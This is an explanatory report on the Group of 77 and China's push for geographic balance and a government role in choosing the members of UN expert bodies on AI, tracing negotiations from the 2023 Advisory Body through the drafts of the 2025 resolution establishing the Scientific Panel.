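# The Group of 77 and China's demands for geographic balance in UN expert bodies on AI

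## The Group of 77, the UN's AI bodies and the first expert group of 2023

The Group of 77 and China ("the Group") is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the United Nations. Since 2023 the UN has set up two bodies of outside experts on artificial intelligence. The first, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, worked from October 2023 to September 2024. The second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, began a three-year term in February 2026. Its findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others.

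The Group wants developing countries to have a fair share of the experts' seats, and its member governments to have a say in choosing the experts. These requests are separate because a Secretary-General could choose a balanced panel without consulting governments, and governments' nominations could produce an unbalanced one.

### The bloc and how it negotiates

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, and kept the name as membership grew. By its own account, the Group exists to promote its members' "collective economic interests" and to strengthen their negotiating position across the UN system. Much of that work concerns seats and votes in institutions that richer countries dominate. In the *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), for instance, the Group's heads of state and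 government pressed for a realignment of quota shares at the International Monetary Fund and a review of shareholdings at the World Bank. The Group's demands about AI bodies continue its older demands for a larger say in international institutions.

The figure of 134 includes the State of Palestine, which is a UN observer, so the Group contains 133 of the UN's 193 member states, or 69 per cent. The *List of Negotiating Groups* published by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) secretariat has 135 names under the Group because it also includes the Cook Islands, which takes part only in the climate talks.

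The bloc is called "the Group of 77 and China" because China's place in it is ambiguous. An older Group of 77 page refers to 133 member states "plus China" and states that there is only one type of membership. According to TRENDS Research, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, China supports the Group's policies but does not consider itself a member. Because the bloc also issues its statements in China's name, the counts below include Chinese experts as part of the Group.

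The Group's chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uganda held it in 2024, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. Each region chooses its own candidate. The Iraqi News Agency reported that the UN's Asia-Pacific Group unanimously backed Iraq, which had never held the post. The chair coordinates the members and speaks for them, but another delegation can negotiate on their behalf. During the 2025 talks on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, Iraq delivered the Group's formal statements, while Kenya's diplomats represented the Group in the negotiations for eight months. The Group of 77 (2025) thanked them in its closing statement.

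This arrangement is very useful for a small mission in New York. The members agree on a position, one delegation presents it, and the rest need not send a specialist to every session. But reaching agreement takes time, and probably makes the position less precise, because one text has to suit countries as different as Singapore and Somalia. When talks began on the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital technology that governments concluded in September 2024, Uganda's deputy ambassador, Godfrey Kwoba, asked the organisers for longer gaps between drafts. The Group of 77 (2024) warned that states could not "effectively coordinate positions" without them.

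### Regional groups, and a category without a definition

When the UN elects states to its councils and committees, it usually divides the seats among five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others. The "others" include Canada, Australia, New Zealand and, for elections, the United States. The Human Rights Council, for example, has 47 seats: 13 each for Africa and Asia-Pacific, eight for Latin America and the Caribbean, seven for Western Europe and others, and six for Eastern Europe. These numbers are roughly proportional to the number of countries in each region. For experts who sit as individuals, UN texts tend to call for geographic balance without fixing the number of seats for each region.

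Regional groups are also a poor guide to which countries count as developing. Japan and South Korea are in the Asia-Pacific group with Nepal and Yemen. The UN keeps an official list of the least developed countries, but it has no single definition of a "developing country", and its agencies use different ones. Membership of the Group of 77 often serves as a substitute, with some odd results. The Group includes Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not Mexico, a founding member that left in 1994, according to the Group's history of its origins.

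### How the Secretary-General picked 39 experts

The Advisory Body was the first test of how the UN would choose members for an expert group on AI. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had proposed it in 2020, and his staff opened a public call for nominations in August 2023. The UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the page that carried the call, promised a membership that was "geographically representative" and balanced by gender and age. People could nominate themselves or anyone else, and governments had no reserved role. The Secretariat would judge each nominee on "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute".

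It did not explain what suitability meant. Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter in the name of 28 civil society organisations, objected to this. The signatories, among them networks from Bangladesh, Nigeria and Brazil, wanted the UN to publish its criteria and, afterwards, the nominations. They also considered three weeks too short for a wide range of groups to agree on candidates, and asked for six more weeks. Nominations still closed on 31 August. These complaints came from campaigners rather than the Group, but both were concerned that outsiders could not see how the choice was made.

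The Secretariat had planned for "up to 32 experts", according to the UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, an early description of the project. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations, and Guterres named 39 members on 26 October 2023. In his launch speech, published by the UN as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he called them "geographically diverse" and warned that a handful of companies and countries held most of the world's AI expertise. The members served in a personal capacity, although at least eight held posts in national governments or parliaments at the time.

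The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a country for 38 of the body's 39 members, all except Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Seventeen of the 38 came from Group countries: two each from China and India, and one each from Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Singapore, South Africa, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Zimbabwe. The Group therefore had 45 per cent of these 38 seats, while its countries make up 69 per cent of the UN's members.

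Sorting the same 38 people by regional group shows where the gap lay.

| Regional group | UN member states | Share of UN members | Advisory Body members | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 6 | 16% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 11 | 29% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 11% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 14 | 37% |

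Asia-Pacific got almost exactly its share, although three of its 11 experts came from Japan and South Korea. Africa and Latin America got well under theirs. If the 38 seats had been divided in the same proportions as those of the Human Rights Council, Western Europe and others would have had about six instead of 14, and Africa ten or eleven instead of six. But the Council consists of states, and nobody had promised to apply its formula to a group of experts.

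Counting by nationality also somewhat overstates the Group's share. Four of the 17 worked for institutions in richer countries: Abeba Birhane of Ethiopia for the Mozilla Foundation, Nazneen Rajani of India for the AI company Hugging Face, Maria Vanina Martinez Posse of Argentina for a Spanish research institute, and James Manyika of Zimbabwe for Google's parent company. Without them the Group's count drops to 13, about a third of the body. Whether to exclude them is debatable, since someone who grew up in Addis Ababa or Harare may well bring what the Group says is missing. The choice of measure also affects the balance between the two co-chairs, Manyika and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. By nationality, one was from the South and one from the North, but both worked for employers in the North, an American company and a European government.

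In January 2024 Guterres told the Group's leaders in Kampala that the body was "balanced 50 per cent North and 50 per cent South", in a speech that Future Media News reprinted as *‘Hold Developed States to Account for Climate Justice’, Secretary-General Urges* (2024). He did not define either half. Adding Mexico to the Group's 17 gives 18 of 38, or 47 per cent, so his claim is roughly right if "South" means something a little wider than the Group. But an even split is only one idea of balance, and it favours the North relative to population, since Guterres put the Group's share of the world's population at 80 per cent in the same speech.

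### What the Group said at the time

The Group said very little about the membership of the Advisory Body, although it had taken up technology as a theme in 2023. Its leaders held a summit on science, technology and innovation in Havana that September, weeks before Guterres named the experts, and it sent written proposals for the Global Digital Compact the same year. Its main statements on AI from early 2024 concern the role of governments in decisions, not the nationality of advisers.

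On 12 February 2024 Kwoba asked for "full and equal participation of all countries" in any process that produced recommendations on governing AI internationally. He wanted the UN to lead and technology to be transferred on favourable terms. He also insisted that the Compact remain a "Member State driven process", regardless of what companies and campaigners contributed. On 29 February his colleague Marvin Ikondere, speaking for the Group of 77, suggested that the Advisory Body's final report "could include important recommendations" for the Compact (Group of 77, 2024). Neither speech praised or criticised the body's membership.

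The Group accepted the Advisory Body as a useful source of ideas, so it would be a mistake to read the dispute of 2025 back into 2023. In 2024 the Group asked for all governments to make the decisions. That principle has more to do with who chooses the experts than with where they come from, and by August 2025 the Group's list of priorities included "meaningful participation in nomination processes".

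### From the Advisory Body's report to the Global Digital Compact

The best-known figure supporting the Group's case comes from the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. The initiatives ranged from the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and of the G20 to the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia-Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none in Western Europe and others.

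The same exercise found that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, a figure the UN's press release emphasized, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. This figure deserves less weight because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, which has seven member countries, so no higher figure was possible. The figure of 118 is more reliable, with some qualifications. The members left out the UN's own texts on AI, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on ethics, along with purely regional efforts, and they did not count a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was. Several of the seven initiatives were also limited to groups that most countries could never have joined, which makes the number weaker evidence of deliberate exclusion but barely affects its accuracy as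 a description of who took part.

To fill the gap, the Advisory Body proposed several new institutions, including an AI standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund for AI and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Its first recommendation was an independent scientific panel of "diverse multidisciplinary experts", who would serve unpaid and as individuals. The panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, shorter quarterly digests, and special reports when new dangers emerged. The recommendation set no regional shares. The second was a policy dialogue, open to all governments and to companies and civil society, which would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings to discuss the panel's reports. Both followed the model of climate change, where scientists assess the evidence in one body and governments negotiate in another.

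In August 2024, before the Advisory Body's final report appeared, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) noted that drafts of the Compact already contained a scientific panel, in line with the body's interim report. Governments adopted the Compact that September at the Summit of the Future in New York, with both a panel and a dialogue in it. Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, spoke there for the Group of 77 (2024) and singled out the yearly dialogue among the things agreed, but did not mention the panel.

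The Compact commits governments to establish, within the UN, a multidisciplinary scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographical representation". It does not define the phrase, which could mean an even split between North and South, seats in proportion to the number of countries, or seats in proportion to population. On the figures above, those readings would give the Group's experts roughly 50, 69 or 80 per cent of the places respectively. Governments left the question of who would appoint the panel to a further negotiation, which the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, a member of the Group, led from January 2025.

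## The case for a government role and the case for independent experts

On 19 February 2025, governments met in New York to give their views on how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue should work. The Group and the Nordic countries both wanted experts from all regions, but they disagreed about whether governments should help choose the Panel's leaders and experts or have any part in its work afterwards.

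### The Group's model: the climate panel

The Group of 77 asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research since 1988. The IPCC's members are governments, although it is known as a body of scientists. In a June 2026 article, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes how governments and scientists share the work. He negotiated for the Group before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so he knows the dispute over the AI panel from one side.

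All IPCC member governments sit in a plenary, which sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest, and helps decide which questions the scientists will examine. It also elects a bureau, a smaller leadership group that runs the process. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and members of the bureau choose mostly from those lists. The authors assess the published research and draft the report, and governments comment on the drafts. The authors remain responsible for the evidence and the conclusions, but the plenary must approve the wording of the summary for policymakers by consensus before it is published.

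The Group's version for AI, as it set it out in February and March 2025, had these parts:

- a plenary of government representatives;
- a bureau that member states would elect on the basis of "equitable geographical representation";
- an executive or steering committee, which the Group mentioned in February without saying who would sit on it;
- working groups of independent scientists, chosen on merit through a process of nomination and review like the IPCC's.

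The Group wanted strong representation of developing countries at every level. Its two requests overlap in the bureau, which states would elect under a regional rule. If the bureau then chose the scientists, as in the IPCC, governments would influence the whole membership without appointing any scientists themselves.

On 14 March the Group of 77 gave its reason as "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Oweke argues that governments trust an institution if they think it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, and that they can easily ignore findings from scientists who work in complete isolation from them. In a companion article, *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke adds that developing countries have spent years trying to correct tax rules that the OECD wrote and a debt system that creditors largely run. Many of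 them want AI governance at the UN so that they do not come to depend on technology and rules they had no part in making. More seats for their nationals would only partly meet that concern, because an expert who serves as an individual does not answer to any government.

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), issued on 28 February by the co-facilitators, the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors, suggested open nominations overseen by a selection committee. Two weeks later, the Group's delegate said it "strongly rejects" this, since states would elect the bureau and published criteria would settle the choice of scientists. The paper did not say who would sit on the committee or who would appoint it, so it left open who would control the selection. The UN Secretariat had already picked one expert body, in 2023, without explaining its criteria.

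The Group also wanted the Panel to run fellowships or training programmes to increase the supply of experts, which an election rule reserving places for a region cannot do. It cited as precedents the IPCC's scholarships and similar work by IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity.

The Group wanted the Global Dialogue to have two separate tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and one for companies, academics and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. It rejected both the co-facilitators' suggestion of "connected" tracks and the idea of combining the Dialogue with existing meetings. It also hoped for substantial results, such as policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. If the Dialogue met only once a year, the Group wanted it to stay in one place, because moving it around could "hamper the ability of developing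 countries" to take part. The difficulty is probably staff and money. A government with a small foreign service can cover a meeting in a city where it already has diplomats, and they can build experience with the meeting from year to year.

### The case against a government channel

Oweke writes that the Group asked only for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, along with more involvement in nominating experts. He says the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". The request he describes is much milder than the plenary of governments that the Group requested in early 2025. The Group may have lowered its demands during the talks, or he may be describing them generously.

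Developed countries' own statements from February 2025 sound less combative. The *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025), from Sweden's Permanent Mission to the UN, asks for "balanced geographical and gender representation" and a governance structure that ensures independence and transparency. The five Nordic countries did not want the Panel to make policy recommendations or the Dialogue to end in negotiated texts. The Baltic states wanted both bodies to include civil society, scientists and the private sector, and wanted the Dialogue held within existing meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum, according to the *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (2025) from Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither statement mentions a plenary.

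European governments made the argument for independence more clearly once the Panel existed. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called the Panel's scientific excellence and independence "essential to its legitimacy", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). In June 2026 the Panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Assembly. France told them that their legitimacy would depend on detachment from power and money, and that it had worked to secure that detachment when governments set the Panel's terms, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

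Both sides were therefore appealing to legitimacy, which the Group thought came from governments taking part and the Europeans thought came from governments staying out. The European argument is a good one because governments will disagree about AI in any case, and a scientific report can help them only if none of them can claim that a rival wrote it. A finding about surveillance, or about how few countries own the computing power, would be much less useful if ministries had negotiated its wording.

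The Group's members also wanted different things from the Panel. At the June briefing Uruguay, speaking for the Group, asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also hoped for practical ones. India supported the Group's statement but, much like Switzerland, warned the Panel against becoming a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because making them would quickly politicise it.

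### Civil society: wary of states and of companies

Campaigners objected to a government role on different grounds. In April 2025, seven organisations and three researchers wrote to the co-facilitators about a draft that would have placed a committee elected by the General Assembly alongside the experts. In their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), they asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance", fearing that the committee could "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". They also wanted a real role for affected communities and for the countries of the "Global Majority", roughly the countries the Group represents.

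Some civil society groups went further than most governments in seeking to limit companies' role. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* summarises a submission from groups including IT for Change and Media Monitoring Africa, which proposed barring industry-backed members from the Panel but letting it consult companies. The groups also wanted the Panel's work to reflect regional differences in resources, and its funding to give donors no power over the agenda. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* argued that "a purely state-led selection process undermines inclusive, transparent and balanced governance."

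The Group could reply that governments represent affected communities too, and that many campaign organisations depend on Northern donors. But a government can disagree sharply with its citizens about AI, for example over police use of facial recognition. The disagreement over where to hold the Dialogue is a small example of this problem. The Group, which was thinking of diplomats, defended a fixed location as a way to help developing countries participate. The letter's signatories objected to holding the first Dialogue in New York because of the risks to civil society activists from those countries, and preferred somewhere like Geneva.

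### The United States: not the UN's business

The United States rejected the UN's effort altogether. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a UN debate that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios 2025). At the General Assembly the following February, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," she said, according to AP. She also warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and objected to the "non-transparent" way the UN had chosen the Panel.

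Washington also made a case directly to developing countries. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. A focus on speculative risks, he said, protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He said those countries face extra obstacles in money and technical skill, and offered American development finance for buying American AI systems and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help put them to use.

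The complaint about the UN's mandate is weak when applied to the Panel, which summarises research once a year and cannot regulate anyone. It is stronger against the Group's hopes for the Dialogue, because shared governance frameworks would be a step towards international rules. Oweke writes that governments could use the review of the Global Digital Compact, due between late 2027 and mid-2028, to start work on a legal instrument. The offer to developing countries addresses real shortages that the Group itself complains about, but it does little about dependence. A country that runs its public services on American chips and models will have the technology but no say in decisions made in California or Washington. Kratsios answers that the buyer owns the infrastructure and makes its own laws.

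The American position is also a little less absolute than the speeches suggest. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing the potential benefits of coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats and deepfakes. The administration had not decided how to coordinate, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

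Leaving the United States aside, the positions compare as follows.

| | The Group | Nordic and Baltic states | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | States elect the bureau; scientists chosen on merit | Balanced and diverse membership; method not specified | A role for groups outside government |
| Governments' part in the Panel | A plenary of governments | Independent governance (Nordic) | No political influence |
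| Result of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | No negotiated texts (Nordic) | No texts negotiated by states alone |
| Place of the Dialogue | Fixed, if it meets once a year | Alongside or inside existing meetings | Geneva or a similar venue |

### Do experts' origins matter if they represent nobody?

Members of the Panel serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General told them that their assessments must be independent of any government, any company and the UN itself. One could conclude that nationality should make no difference, because good computer scientists from Nairobi and Toronto ought to read the same study the same way.

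The co-chairs' briefing partly supports this view. The Panel's 40 members came from 33 countries, and Ressa said they had found it "remarkably easy to reach consensus across those lines" on most issues. But she also said that members from what she called the global majority had a "very deep voice" in pressing the Panel to look for AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The members gave a lot of attention to the many languages that AI serves badly. On this account, members' origins affected what the Panel discussed more than what it concluded. That would still matter, because the topics a report covers influence what governments later argue about. The evidence is thin, because Ressa was describing her own panel to the governments that had appointed it, and there was no panel with a different membership to compare it with.

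Even a Panel with balanced membership is limited by the available evidence, because it synthesises existing research and does not carry out its own. Indonesia told the co-chairs that evidence from developing countries is scarce, and Morocco said that whole countries have hardly any data. The EU raised the same problem in its *EU Statement* (2026). A member from one of those countries can point out a gap in the research, but has no study to cite that would fill it. In February 2025 the Group asked that the Panel be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. That request got less attention than the dispute over governments' role, but granting it might have done more to change the evidence available to the Panel.

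*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American free-market think tank AEI, notes that panel members receive no pay, which may deter experts in the Global South whose institutions are already short of resources. The workload makes this more plausible. Bengio said that most members had two or three meetings a week in the run-up to the first report. Fellowships like those the Group proposed could widen the pool of future candidates, but would not free a current member from a full teaching load. Even on a geographically balanced panel, members whose employers support their panel work can end up doing more of the drafting.

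### What government involvement costs

Those who wanted governments kept out can point to the IPCC itself. Its assessment cycles last six to seven years, and Oweke acknowledges that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI Panel, by contrast, must report every year. The Assembly appointed its members on 12 February 2026, and their preliminary report was due on 1 July, less than five months later. Even a yearly report may be too slow, and the EU asked the co-chairs what they would do when AI developed faster than that.

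The comparison is less damaging to the Group's case than it looks. IPBES also has a plenary of governments, and its cycles last about three years, so a government role does not in itself require six or seven. Some of the time goes into extensive review of drafts, which improves the science. The delay would also have depended largely on what the plenary did. The Group wanted the same mix of yearly, quarterly and special reports as the Advisory Body. Nearly 200 governments could not have approved all of those by consensus, but the Group did not ask for this in either of its statements. A plenary that elected the bureau, agreed the rules and left the reports to the scientists would have taken little time after the first year. The Group called for "clearly defined roles" for governments and experts but did not define them, which made it easy for opponents to assume that governments would control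 the reports.

The effect on credibility is harder to judge, partly because scientists water down their findings even when governments aren't involved. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But Bengio explained that no member could veto the majority's view. Each could refuse to sign off on the finished text and have the disagreement recorded, though none did. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, by contrast, a government can hold up a sentence it dislikes in the summary, for reasons that may be unrelated to the evidence.

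Opponents of the Group's model tended to overlook one advantage, which is that it gives an outside body control over the experts' rules. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how reports are written. The AI Panel has no such body, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules. Ressa listed several safeguards, including continuing disclosure of interests and limits on who can see documents. But a week after the Panel's report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report still left open how the Panel's independence was "understood, secured and demonstrated". Keeping governments out removes one source of pressure on the experts, but it also removes an outside body that could have guarded against pressure from others, such as the technology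 companies that fund so much AI research.

While the talks were still going on, researchers at Oxford and the University of California proposed a compromise. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) calls for a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The Secretary-General would nominate a slate of experts without current ties to industry or government, and once the council approved it, they would write the yearly report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but it would take a two-thirds majority to change the text, or to approve the report if consensus failed. This would stop a single government from blocking the report, and it suits a yearly timetable much better than the IPCC's rule does.

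The proposal would still let governments rewrite scientists' findings if two-thirds of the 40-member council, or 27 members, agreed. If seats followed UN membership, the Group's countries would hold 27 or 28 of them. The real number could have been lower, because the proposal set some seats aside by region and encouraged states to elect the leading AI countries. A bloc that includes India, Saudi Arabia and Chile would also not often agree on how to amend a paragraph about AI. But a European diplomat who already distrusted any government channel could see that the Group might have enough votes to amend findings on its own.

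## How the rules changed between February and August 2025

To combine these positions into one text, the co-facilitators followed the elements paper of 28 February 2025 with a "zero draft", the first full version, and then five revisions, Rev1 to Rev5. The General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

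The table compares the main versions. Its Rev1 entries are based on CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary that mentions no rule on regional balance or on the Panel's chairs.

| Text | Who selects the experts | Geographic balance | Chairs of the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | A general requirement | No rule |
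| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Equal shares of the 40 seats for the regional groups | Secretary-General appoints one from a developing and one from a developed country |
| Rev1, 15 May | A committee of 20 names 40 members; governments elect half the committee | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40 members, Assembly appoints; "due consideration" for nominations by states and others | A general requirement | Panel elects one from each |
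| Rev3, 24 June | As in Rev2 | Adds "balanced geographic representation" and a limit of two members per nationality | As in Rev2 |
| Rev4, 17 July | As in Rev3, without the clause on nominations | Drops the nationality limit; adds candidates from varying levels of technological development | As in Rev2 |
| Resolution, 26 August | As in Rev4, with "due consideration" for states' nominations | Keeps Rev4's addition; restores the nationality limit | As in Rev2 |

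### Who selects the experts

The zero draft split the Panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, after inviting nominations from governments, other interested groups and networks of AI experts. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, which gave the Group an election by all states, but for the weaker committee. The Expert Committee would oversee everything the Panel published, define its research areas and appoint the chairs of its working groups, while the Advisory Committee would "contribute". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) liked the Expert Committee because it thought a small group could keep pace with the technology, and asked that it have room for scientists from companies.

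Governments went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The co-facilitators then dropped both committees. Under Rev1, an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would name a single panel of 40. The Secretary-General would choose ten of the committee's members. Governments would nominate the other ten and elect them in a new Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly. The Plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input, and decide when and where to hold the next Global Dialogue.

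Rev1 came much closer to the Group's model than the drafts just before and after it. It had a plenary of governments, and if every UN member had a vote there, the Group's members could have decided all ten elected places by voting together. But the Group wanted governments to elect the Panel's leaders, which Rev1 did not provide for, and the Group had already rejected the idea of a selection committee.

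Less than three weeks later, Rev2 removed both the committee and the Plenary. In their covering letter, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), said they had based Rev2 on edits from member states, without naming the states, and on "bridging proposals" for the points in dispute. Under Rev2 (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*), the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people, whom the Assembly would appoint. He would give "due consideration" to nominations from governments and from others. "Closed" presumably meant that the Assembly could accept or refuse the list but not swap names. Rev3 omitted the word, although no later text explicitly gives the Assembly the power to change the list.

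Rev2 drew criticism from people with opposite views. In an article on 17 June, Global Partners Digital called it "a clear regression" from Rev1, with a "more state-centric" way of appointing members. The "more state-centric" description is fair for the last step, since an assembly of governments would now appoint members instead of an independent committee. But governments had also lost their ten committee seats and their Plenary. The article also reported that the Group was not in a position to support the draft, that it wanted institutional arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and that it insisted on the primacy of governments. The article does not mention a complaint about how many seats each region would get.

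Rev3 left the selection procedure mostly unchanged, but Rev4, the United Nations text of 17 July, dropped the promise of due consideration for nominations. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) discusses the other edits to the selection paragraph but not this one, which probably mattered most to the Group.

The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, regarded Rev4 as final. On 17 July they sent a letter putting it under a silence procedure, which meant the text would count as agreed unless a state objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. That left very little time for a bloc as large as the G77 and China to agree on a position.

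Rev4 was not adopted. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog's copy of the UN's list of documents, includes a Rev5 dated 1 August. On 18 August the President of the General Assembly tabled a text for adoption that again included nominations by states (UN General Assembly, *Mandato y modalidades para el establecimiento y funcionamiento*, 2025, in Spanish). The nominations clause therefore returned at some point in the month after the silence procedure.

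It is unclear who objected in July, since neither the co-facilitators' letters nor the speeches at the adoption name anyone. More than one delegation had a motive. The Group had just lost the clause on nominations. The United States disliked the idea of governments agreeing on common positions about AI, and Rev4 would have had them negotiate a declaration. The August text restored states' nominations and reduced the declaration to consultations. Those changes would fit objections from several sides, or a single objection that reopened the whole bargain.

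The restored clause is in one respect better for governments than the original. Rev2 and Rev3 promised due consideration to nominations by "Member States and other nominations", whereas the resolution promises it only to those from member states, though anyone can still answer the open call. The promise is weak because the resolution sets no minimum number and does not require the Secretary-General to explain why he passed someone over. Still, governments had no reserved role when he picked the Advisory Body in 2023.

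Governments disagreed about what the text meant within minutes of adopting it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, Britain said that panel members must "act independently of governments" and that the nationality limit gave no delegation a role in designating them. Iran said that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of member states". The wording supports Britain more than Iran because the Secretary-General draws up the list, but the Assembly's final vote on it also gives member states some authority.

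### What balance the text requires

Under the zero draft, the Assembly was to divide the 40 advisory seats equally among the five regional groups, eight each. This was not especially generous to developing countries. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, which contain nearly all of the Group's members, would have had 24 seats, or 60 per cent, whereas the proportions of the Human Rights Council would have given them about 29. Africa and Asia-Pacific would each have had about three fewer seats than under the Council's proportions, with most of the difference going to the Eastern European group and the Western European and Others group. The draft asked only for general geographical balance among the 20 experts who would run the Panel.

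Neither the revisions of June and July nor the resolution contains such a formula. Rev2 listed "geographic and gender balance" as one of several factors for the Secretary-General to weigh, along with expertise and a mix of disciplines. Rev3, which the United Nations published on 24 June, also put "balanced geographic representation" into the opening sentence that establishes the Panel, making balance part of the Panel's definition as well as a factor in choosing its members. All governments had accepted nearly the same words in the Global Digital Compact nine months earlier, so the phrase was hardly a new concession.

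Rev3 introduced the limit of two members per nationality, which is the resolution's only numerical requirement for balance. With 40 seats, the limit guarantees at least 20 nationalities, but 20 rich countries with two experts each would satisfy it, so it does not guarantee any experts from developing countries. It does stop the countries with the most AI researchers from taking a large block of seats. These include the United States, but also China and India, whose experts count towards the Group's total.

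Rev4 replaced the limit on nationality with one on affiliation, so no more than two members could come from the same institution. This would have allowed a dozen Americans from a dozen universities. The resolution limits both nationality and affiliation. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, objected that the combined rule might exclude outstanding people, especially those with two passports or several employers, while powerful states could still influence appointments quietly. The risk of excluding outstanding people seems small for a panel of 40 in a field this large, but the rule does not explain how to count a dual national. Counting someone under the more convenient passport would weaken the nationality limit.

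Rev4 also required the Secretary-General to take into account candidates from "varying levels of technological development, including from developing countries", and this requirement stayed in the text. It is the only part of the selection clause that mentions developing countries. It may help the poorer members of the Group more than the Group as a whole. Experts from China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would raise the Group's count but add little variety in technological development, while an expert from Malawi or Laos would add to both. But the wording is loose, because it concerns who the candidates are and sets no share of the seats.

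### One co-chair from a developed country, one from a developing country

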